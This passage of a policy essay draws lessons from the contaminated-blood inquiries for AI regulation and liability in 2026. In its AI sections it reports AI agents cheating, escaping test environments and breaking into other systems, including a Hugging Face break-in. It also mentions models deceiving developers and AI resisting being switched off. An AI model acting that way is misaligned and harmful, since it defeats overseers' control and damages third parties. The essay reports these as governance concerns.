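Meanwhile, in 2002, several patients went to the police. A prosecutor advised that charges should be seriously considered if it emerged that officials had knowingly let dangerous products stay in use, but the police saw no likelihood of a viable prosecution. In Scotland, the detective who reviewed four cases thought they merited a criminal investigation, but the Crown Office decided against one. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, never held a full hearing on any complaint. The Infected Blood Inquiry found that the council's examiners had tended to accept the doctors' accounts and had closed some cases that its screeners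 wanted to take further.

In June 1989 Charles Dobson, a health department official, wrote that people with haemophilia had received the best treatment available in the light of medical knowledge. Langstaff could find no evidence for this claim, but governments repeated it to patients for around twenty years and used it to refuse both payments and an inquiry. They also kept saying that hepatitis C screening had begun as soon as the technology allowed, even after Mr Justice Burton had ruled otherwise in 2001. Ministers made these claims on the advice of officials, who relied on the files.

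Many of those files no longer existed. When the department was defending lawsuits over HIV in 1990, its lawyers found that papers about Britain's failure to make enough of its own concentrate were missing. David Owen, the minister who had promised money for domestic production in 1975, later learned that the department had destroyed the papers from his private office. Langstaff thought the destruction could have been routine.

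Langstaff was more suspicious about the files of the committee that had advised on hepatitis C screening. Someone marked them for destruction in 1993, and staff destroyed them between 1994 and 1998, including one volume that had not reached its review date. In 2006 the department blamed an error, probably by an inexperienced employee. Langstaff tentatively concluded that someone had more likely than not chosen the files because of what was in them, though he thought a high-level conspiracy highly unlikely. His team recovered all the minutes and most of the papers from other sources. Some of the department's other lost documents turned up with the solicitors who had represented the patients.

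Bloom died in 1992 and Galbraith in 2008, so the inquiry had to work out what each had said on 13 July 1983 from papers and other people's memories. More than 400 patients also died between the start of the inquiry and August 2022.

Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, told the inquiry that the delay happened because ministers and the Treasury did not want an inquiry, knowing it might recommend large sums in compensation.

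### Compensation and candour

From the late 1980s, British governments paid some patients through charities and special funds, without admitting fault. Until 2003 they refused to pay patients infected with hepatitis C alone. After the inquiry's first interim report, the government made interim payments to about 4,500 people, and in October 2024 it set aside £11.8 billion for full compensation.

Langstaff was still asking for changes when he closed the inquiry on 31 March 2026, nearly two years after its main report. In his final letter (Infected Blood Inquiry, 2026), he asked the government to listen to the Hepatitis C Trust, a patients' charity, and to lawyers who had found apparent mistakes in the compensation regulations. Ministers had still not settled all the terms, and families affected by hepatitis were waiting for the government's response to a public consultation.

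In September 2025 the government introduced the Public Office (Accountability) Bill in response to official secrecy. It is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster in which 97 people died and police falsely blamed the fans. The bill would give public officials a legal duty to be candid with inquiries and investigations, and make it a crime to seriously mislead the public. In March 2026 Langstaff said government departments were preparing for it, and suggested they copy the Scottish blood service, which had tried to learn from the evidence while the inquiry was still sitting.

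A duty like this would make it riskier to destroy or withhold a file. It would do less to stop the claims that patients heard for decades. Clarke considered "no conclusive proof" accurate, and the ministers who repeated the line about the best available treatment mostly believed it, so a prosecutor would have trouble showing that they meant to mislead anyone. Stopping a false claim that everyone in a department believes requires someone outside it who can check the claim.

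### Whether blame changes behaviour

The Institute of Medicine committee thought that American officials in 1983 had chosen measures that exposed them to little criticism. At the time, the complaints came mostly from donors, blood banks and manufacturers. After the trials and inquiries, officials had more to fear from being blamed for an infection, so the same habit of avoiding criticism could have made them too cautious about vCJD.

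There is some evidence that holding people to account made blood services too cautious. Many went through a period of putting safety above everything else, and the vCJD donor bans stayed in place after the evidence had stopped supporting them.

The details fit less well. Britain acted early and spent heavily, though nobody there had faced a trial or a public inquiry over blood. Its transfusion leaders agreed on precautions in April 1996, three weeks after the government's humiliation over BSE and long after the convictions in Paris. The United States, which had prosecuted no officials, and Canada, where Krever had just reported, announced their bans on the same day in 1999. Ireland had held two tribunals on blood, yet it lifted its ban in 2019, before any of the others, though it also had more to gain because so many of its people had lived in Britain.

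Langstaff found no direct evidence that the infections of the 1980s had prompted later changes in the health service, though he thought an unrecorded wish to avoid the same mistakes might have played a part. The length of the bans is probably due more to regulators' everyday fear of being blamed for an infection, which they have whether or not anyone has gone to prison.

Living through a scandal does not always make people more cautious either. Renzo Matsushita, who received the longest sentence in the Green Cross case, had been a health official before he joined the company. The Los Angeles Times' *Three Japanese Execs Sentenced in HIV Scandal* reports that he had negotiated with the victims of thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects and that Japan was slow to withdraw. In 2003 Luc Montagnier, who led the team that first isolated HIV, complained that the French authorities had learned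 nothing from their own trials.

Blame most clearly affected what people were willing to write down or tell others. Fear of legal action prompted some of Joseph Bove's advice to American blood banks in 1982, and it helped to delay the tracing of British patients with hepatitis C. In June 1989, with the HIV court cases approaching, British haemophilia directors were advised to agree if patients asked them to act as expert witnesses, because otherwise the patients would look for experts "from outside the Directors' group". When someone at the same meeting asked whether the directors might study what had gone wrong, the reply was that they should spend their time on more productive matters, such as research.

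### Paying without proving fault

Krever's first recommendation was that Canada compensate everyone seriously injured by blood or blood products, whether or not anyone was at fault. Some of his admirers regard no-fault compensation as part of the precautionary principle. Regulators may feel less pressure to block every new treatment that carries a small risk if they know that any victims will receive help.

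Canadian governments rejected no-fault compensation. Ministers argued that they should pay only where they could have prevented the harm, and they feared that paying without fault would spread to the rest of medicine. So in 1998 they offered compensation for hepatitis C only to people infected between 1986 and mid-1990, when surrogate tests existed and Canada did not use them. Someone infected in December 1985 got nothing, while someone infected a month later qualified. In 2006, after years of dispute, the federal government offered $1.023 billion to the people it had left out, so governments eventually paid most of what they had tried to avoid.

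The Institute of Medicine committee also asked the US government to consider a no-fault compensation scheme for people harmed by blood products. The best American evidence that such a scheme can work comes from vaccines. In the early 1980s, lawsuits drove most manufacturers of the whooping cough vaccine out of the market. In 1986 Congress created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove negligence. The remaining companies kept producing.

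It is less clear that no-fault compensation makes regulators bolder. New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries regardless of fault since 1974, and its scheme covers injuries from medical treatment. But it kept its vCJD blood donation ban until February 2024, after the US, Australia and Canada had dropped theirs. One country is weak evidence, but the result makes sense, because a regulator can still be blamed for harm even when a fund pays the compensation. The stronger argument for no-fault compensation is that victims get help while they are alive, and that doctors and officials have one less reason to hide what happened.

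### Who answers for AI in late 2026

The new laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to publish their plans and report what goes wrong. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) compares the state laws. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) covers the audits, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) covers the European powers.

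| Law | Applies from | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
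| EU AI Act | August 2026 for the Commission's enforcement powers | European Commission may evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers |

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first. In *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026), Fortune put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year, or $1 million roughly every ten minutes. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be about $1.5 billion for OpenAI. Only the European fine is large enough to affect a release decision. The American laws will have more effect through publicity, or by giving a court evidence that a company broke its own rules.

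The reporting duty is also narrower than it sounds. California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a company could argue it had nothing to report. In 1982, doctors told the CDC about three men with pneumonia without first having to decide whether the cases were the start of a catastrophe.

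California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Foreseeability was also the issue in Abe's trial, and here too it may depend on dates. OpenAI can argue that nothing on this scale had happened before July, while the state can point to earlier incidents in which agents cheated or escaped their test environments. Whoever wins, a company whose agents do the same thing in 2027 will find it very hard to claim that it had no warning.

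The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of tests and hacked other systems. The Commission may first have to establish that it has jurisdiction. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). If they are right, the Commission can punish a company for what its product does after release, but perhaps not for an accident during testing before release.

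These laws penalize companies, whereas France and Japan imprisoned individuals. The prospect of prison probably deters an executive more than a fine does. But the French cases depended on what people knew, so an executive who feared prison might prefer not to receive an alarming test result in writing. A personal penalty would be safer if it applied to hiding or destroying evidence, because executives would then gain less protection from staying ignorant or silent.

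### The records an inquiry would need

The blood inquiries depended on ordinary office paper. Draft letters showed a warning disappearing between one version and the next, and an annotated agenda showed what the chairman expected to conclude before the meeting began. For an AI disaster, investigators would want the equivalent:

- dated results of every dangerous-capability test, including tests of models the company never released
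- minutes and messages about each decision to release, delay or restrict a model, including objections
- drafts of system cards and of reports to regulators
- logs of what the agents did in any serious incident
- a copy of the model itself

Investigators could rerun tests on a saved AI model, much as researchers tested stored blood samples to measure how common HIV had been among donors. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but the commitment is voluntary.

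The law requires much less. Under SB 53, a company that blacks out part of a published safety document must keep the full version for five years. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act commit to keeping safety documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market. Neither rule clearly covers internal messages or discarded drafts. American courts expect companies to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, so OpenAI should be keeping its records of the July break-in. A company with no reason to expect a lawsuit may be free to delete similar records.

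A rule to keep records for five years from July 1983 would have expired in July 1988, before the British HIV litigation began. A ten-year rule would have expired in 1993, when someone was marking the hepatitis C files for destruction. AI harms may appear faster than liver disease, but public inquiries are usually slow to start. Test reports, minutes and drafts take up little space, and a legal duty to keep them for 30 years would cost a large developer almost nothing. The logs of millions of agents take up much more, so it might be reasonable to require long storage only for logs connected with an incident.

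### Liability for harm from AI

People harmed by an AI model can already sue in many countries, though they usually have to prove negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts do not excuse a company just because its competitors were equally careless. In 1932 a court held the owners of a tugboat liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boat had no working radio receiver, although few tugs carried one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer that omits a cheap safeguard could be negligent even if most of the industry omits it too. Voluntary safety standards could also become evidence of what a reasonable company does.

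Proving causation would be harder. French prosecutors could not show when each patient had caught HIV, and a hospital may never learn which AI model, if any, helped the criminals who encrypted its records. France later eased this problem for people with hepatitis C. Under a law of March 2002, a claimant has to produce evidence that makes infection by transfusion a reasonable presumption but does not have to prove it, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

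The EU proposed something similar for AI in a draft liability directive, but abandoned it in early 2025. It did adopt a new product liability directive, which member states must apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The new directive updates the law under which British hepatitis C patients won their case in 2001 without proving negligence, and it covers software, including AI. But only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

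A very large disaster could also bankrupt the developer before the victims were paid. In nuclear power, the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is meant to get money to victims quickly by requiring operators to carry insurance and capping their liability at the most that insurers will cover. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI companies a similar cap in return for certified safety practices and thorough documentation, which would give companies a reason to keep the records an inquiry would need. But any damage above the cap would fall on the victims or the taxpayer, and a company that knows its losses are limited has less reason to prevent the worst accidents.

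A levy on the largest AI developers could finance a no-fault fund. The fund would work well for events with identifiable victims, such as an attack that investigators trace to escaped agents, but badly for diffuse harms such as lost jobs or online fraud, where nobody could say who qualified. If every developer paid the same rate, careful companies would subsidise careless ones. The Illinois audits might eventually help, since the fund could charge more to a company with a poor audit or a history of incidents.

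Such a fund should pay only for the harm, and companies that conceal a danger should still face fines and prosecution. It would also need to exist before the disaster. Britain did not create its compensation authority for infected blood until 2024, and by then many of the people it was meant to help had died.

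## How far the comparison with AI can be trusted

British law lets ministers set up a public inquiry when events have caused, or could cause, public concern. In practice these events are mostly disasters and scandals, and governments rarely hold inquiries into warnings that officials were right to ignore. In the letter that closed the Infected Blood Inquiry, Langstaff mentioned inquiries into the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion, the Grenfell Tower fire and Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered his patients.

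This limits what anyone can learn from the blood record. Suppose that officials receive 100 warnings as persuasive as Galbraith's, that ten are correct, and that officials ignore them all. Ten disasters follow, and ten inquiries each find that officials ignored a clear warning. All ten reports could be accurate, but their readers would learn nothing about the other 90 warnings. Whether officials should have acted on all 100 depends partly on the harm and expense of responding to 90 false alarms, which none of the inquiries would have examined.

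### Judging a decision after the outcome is known

Knowing the outcome also makes a warning look stronger than it did at the time. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In another experiment, people who had been told the result still gave inflated figures when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

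In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found a similar effect in judgements about precautions. They described a city that could pay for flood protection. About three quarters of the people who judged the choice in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the protection. Most of those told that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent. Warning people about hindsight bias made no significant difference, so an inquiry cannot remove the bias just by deciding to ignore what happened later.

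Langstaff and the IOM committee took more concrete steps to judge past decisions fairly. The Infected Blood Inquiry devoted three chapters to what doctors, officials and companies knew, or should have known, at the time. Langstaff pointed out that the British subcommittee could not have known what Rodell told the FDA's advisers, because Rodell spoke six days after it met. The inquiry also let people reply to criticism before publishing it, although Bloom and several others had died. The IOM committee judged the FDA's recall policy on the information available on 19 July 1983, the day the advisers met. It also compared the response with the usual pace of regulation, and called it "relatively swift" in its early stages.

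The best protection against hindsight bias is evidence of what people did before they knew the outcome. In May 1983, while Bloom was reassuring patients, his centre in Cardiff issued new treatment guidelines. The Infected Blood Inquiry reports that they recommended DDAVP, cryoprecipitate or British concentrate for children and people with mild haemophilia. Patients with severe haemophilia who had never used imported concentrate were to avoid it where possible. Bloom had also told the Public Health Laboratory Service that one of his patients probably had AIDS, although he was telling the Haemophilia Society that there was no proven British case.

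Bloom's centre evidently thought the risk serious enough to change treatment, so the finding that doctors had reason to act owes little to hindsight. Claims about how quickly Britain could have made more cryoprecipitate are more vulnerable to hindsight, because they depend on the memories of transfusion directors who knew how many patients had died by the time they gave evidence.

Hindsight also makes it easy to overlook theories that turned out to be wrong. In 1982 some doctors blamed poppers for AIDS. Banning the drug would probably have prevented few cases, if any.

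### Warnings that did not come true

Every case study in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) was about a danger that officials had failed to prevent in time. The editors had asked industry for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in a later volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find such cases. They collected 88 that somebody had described as over-regulation.

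They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected danger did not exist.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | BSE and vCJD |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
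| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution could create another risk | 6 | Removing nitrites from cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the FDA's slowness to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, and that fear of false alarms should not stop regulators from taking justified precautions.

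Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) first published the analysis in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. In a sharp reply, *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the idea of checking the record but objected that the analysis used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as "real".

Requiring high confidence also favours precaution, because a case still in doubt cannot count as a false alarm. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms could rise from four to 36. Hansen and Tickner were also mainly testing whether a danger existed, so the vCJD donor bans would not count as a false alarm even though some lasted far too long, because blood did transmit the disease.

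The list also contains only precautions that somebody had complained about, so it cannot show how often precautions in general are unnecessary. It is better evidence of how reliable such complaints are. Critics had dismissed at least 28 dangers that Hansen and Tickner judged to be real, so officials should not assume that a regulation is excessive just because someone says it is.

### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

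In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Many scientists thought major epidemics came every 11 years, and the last three had been in 1946, 1957 and 1968. New strains also tended to appear at the end of one flu season and spread widely in the next.

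In March the CDC's advisers recommended vaccinating the whole population. President Gerald Ford agreed, and later said he would "rather be ahead of the curve than behind it". British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms. The researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely, but the American programme went ahead.

About 40 million people received the vaccine before the CDC stopped the programme in December, and the pandemic never came. By the time the programme stopped, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves, including six deaths. The disease affected one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. At those rates, 200 to 400 vaccinated people would have developed it, and about 10 to 20 would have died.

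That does not prove Ford was wrong to act. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans. If vaccinating a fifth of the population had prevented a fifth of the deaths in a similar pandemic, it would have saved about 6,600 lives. The vaccine caused 20 deaths, so the program would have saved more lives than it took, on average, if the chance of a pandemic was more than about 0.3%. Nobody knew the vaccine's death toll in advance, but the scientists who expected a pandemic thought the chance of one was much higher than 0.3%.

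The officials' clearer mistake was neglecting an intermediate option. One of the CDC's advisers suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were better signs of a pandemic. The CDC's director and a few advisers dismissed the idea during a break because they thought distribution would take too long. Their worry was reasonable, since only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before the 1957 outbreak took off. But the whole committee should have discussed the idea. Storing the vaccine would have avoided exposing the 40 million people to side effects before there was a stronger reason to accept them.

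Langstaff thought that British officials in 1983 should have asked about AIDS, "Is there any reason to think it will not come to the UK?" This was a good question, and the answer was no. An American official who had asked the same question about swine flu in 1976 would also have found no reason to rule out an epidemic. The question can help officials decide whether to prepare, but they can't use it to tell a true warning from a false one.

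### When prevention works

A successful precaution can look like a false alarm, which Langstaff called a paradox of good public health. He accepted that when a threat does not appear, it can be hard to tell whether the system worked or the risk was small enough to ignore.

Inquiries into disasters leave out successful precautions as well as false alarms. Omitting the false alarms makes precaution look better than it is, and omitting the successes makes it look worse. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so we can't use the contaminated blood inquiries to estimate how often precaution is worthwhile.

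Some of the 88 alleged false alarms may have looked exaggerated because governments had acted. Critics in the 1990s counted acid rain and damage to the ozone layer among them. In 1996 an American government programme found that acid rain had harmed high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States, and that the damage might spread if pollution did not fall. A critic who saw that most forests were healthy could easily have concluded that the pollution controls were pointless.

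AI companies can sometimes directly measure how well a precaution works. Anthropic tried the same attacks on a model with and without its filters, so it could count how many the filters stopped. Blood services could not ethically run such a test, because it would have meant giving patients infected blood. But Anthropic's count doesn't show how many of the blocked attacks would have led to harm, because many people who try to trick a model are testing it or are curious.

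### A danger with no victims yet

In 1983 doctors knew who was most at risk from concentrate and had seen what AIDS did to patients. No AI model has caused a catastrophe, and experts disagree about what one would look like. Langstaff used the example of a loose bolt on an airliner, which engineers should tighten without waiting for a crash. They can do this because they know what the bolt holds in place, but nobody understands AI catastrophe well enough to identify the faults that could lead to one.

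The comparison with HIV is weaker because Galbraith's case for suspending imports depended on patients who were already ill, and there is no such evidence for a catastrophe caused by AI. The response to vCJD in 1996 is a closer match, because nobody had yet seen blood transmit it. But even in that case, doctors had already diagnosed the disease in ten people, and knew that others had caught an older form of CJD from hormones extracted from human tissue.

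The comparison is much better for AI agents that break into computer systems than for human extinction. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim of such a break-in, the type of harm is familiar, and it could happen again. The blood cases therefore give stronger support to precautions against hacking.

### Substitutes and mistakes that cannot be undone

Many patients could have used cryoprecipitate, DDAVP or British concentrate, so they would have lost less from a ban on imports. Similarly, Hansen and Tickner found that the false alarm about food irradiation did little harm to consumers because food companies could also reduce contamination through better hygiene.

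Customers can usually keep using the previous AI model while a new one is briefly delayed, as they did when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. This favours precaution, but it does not support halting all AI development, because no existing product can replace a medicine that only a more capable model would have discovered.

HIV infection was permanent for the patient, but a country could prevent further infections by heating its concentrate. The worst AI outcomes might leave nobody able to correct the mistake or hold an inquiry into it, for example if people lost control of AI models that resist being switched off. AI could also harm people who had never used it, whereas a patient who accepted the risk of concentrate at least received the treatment.

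These are reasons for more caution than the blood cases would justify, but they can be taken too far. A one-in-100,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, more than 25 times the UK toll from infected blood. Almost any precaution looks worthwhile on that basis, even if the probability is made up. Some precautions are also hard to undo, such as a law that gives one agency or company lasting control over AI. Irreversibility is a better argument for caution about particular steps, such as publishing a model's weights, than for a general presumption against AI.

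### Competitors and speed

Britain could have protected its patients by suspending imports in 1983, whatever other countries did. An AI company that pauses may not protect anyone, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause. Suppose, with invented figures, that three companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, which makes the total risk 5.9%. If one company pauses and the others carry on as before, the risk falls to 4.0%. But if its staff and customers move to the other two, and the extra resources raise their risk to 3% each, the total risk is 5.9% again.

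The plasma industry may have had a mild version of this problem. Donors whom Alpha turned away in December 1982 could have tried to sell their plasma to another company until Alpha's competitors adopted similar rules.

Competition is therefore a reason to prefer rules that apply to every developer over a pause by one, but it is a much weaker excuse for neglecting other precautions. If OpenAI isolates its agents properly during tests, they will not break into other companies' computers, even if a competitor is careless with its own.

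The pace of change in AI makes waiting riskier. It took 21 months to get from the first AIDS cases in people with haemophilia to Gallo's announcement of the virus. If METR's trend continued for 21 months, the time horizons of the newest AI models would grow more than fiftyfold. If a regulator waited that long for settled evidence, the models it described would be obsolete.

Precautions also go out of date more quickly, so a detailed rule about today's models may be useless or harmful in two years. However, researchers can learn about AI models faster than doctors could learn about AIDS. They can run a model thousands of times in a day, remove its safeguards and compare the results. They could therefore gather a lot of evidence during a delay of a few weeks, if they use it for testing.

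### Precaution or clearly defined harm

Canadian researchers have recently debated whether governments should apply the precautionary principle to AI. In 2026 the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, responded to the federal government's plan to spread AI use throughout the economy. It called for comprehensive AI legislation and for slower development, or pauses in adoption, until there is "conclusive evidence" that AI systems are safe and effective in a given context. It objected to accepting "real present harms in exchange for speculative future benefits". Its concerns include lost jobs, workplace surveillance, energy use and damage to democracy.

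Schwanen (2025) argued in *Canada’s AI strategy needs to avoid excessive precaution* that regulators should prevent "clearly spelled out harm" to privacy, reputation, competition and security. Schwanen, who works at the market-oriented C.D. Howe Institute, objects to a prescriptive approach that "presumes to know who will cause which harms how". Schwanen argues that companies need room to experiment because AI changes constantly, and that talent and inventions will go to countries that offer opportunities for growth. Schwanen still wants regulators to track who could use AI to do harm, and to adopt new tools against problems such as deepfakes and price-fixing.

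The blood cases support the centre's view that governments can act before anyone has proved harm, but not its demand for conclusive evidence of safety. Heated concentrate would have failed that test in March 1983, when nobody had shown that heating worked against AIDS. Keeping it off the market would have left patients using the unheated version. Requiring conclusive proof of safety can be as dangerous as requiring conclusive proof of harm, especially when the new product may be safer than the old one. The centre's position is easier to defend in cases such as medical AI, where a hospital can keep using its existing methods until there is a good trial.

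The blood inquiries don't address many of the centre's other concerns, such as whether AI-generated art devalues human work or how a country should share the gains from automation.

The record is evidence against limiting regulation to harm that has already happened, though Schwanen does not quite propose this. A harm can be clearly described before anyone suffers it, as Galbraith did in May 1983 by naming the product, the patients and the disease. The vCJD bans give some support to Schwanen's worry about trying to prevent everything that could go wrong. The plasma industry is harder to fit into Schwanen's defence of profit-driven companies. Alpha screened donors before the blood banks did, perhaps for commercial reasons, but Cutter saw the task force on surrogate tests as a way to delay the tests.

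Schwanen's approach is least convincing for disasters that nobody could reverse. Experiments are useful for learning if a regulator can correct the mistakes, as with a misleading chatbot or a price-fixing algorithm, but they are a poor way to find out whether a model can escape human control. For such disasters, a regulator needs evidence from tests before release, and may have to act on a danger that nobody can yet describe in detail.

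Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell took a position between these in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argued that demanding very strong evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries have used such demands to delay action. They wanted the first AI regulations to make it easier to find and study the risks, for example by requiring companies to disclose more.

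The history of contaminated blood strongly supports this proposal, since British officials repeatedly lacked information they could have asked for. But research can also become a reason to wait, as it did for the Canadian Red Cross when it considered surrogate tests for hepatitis.
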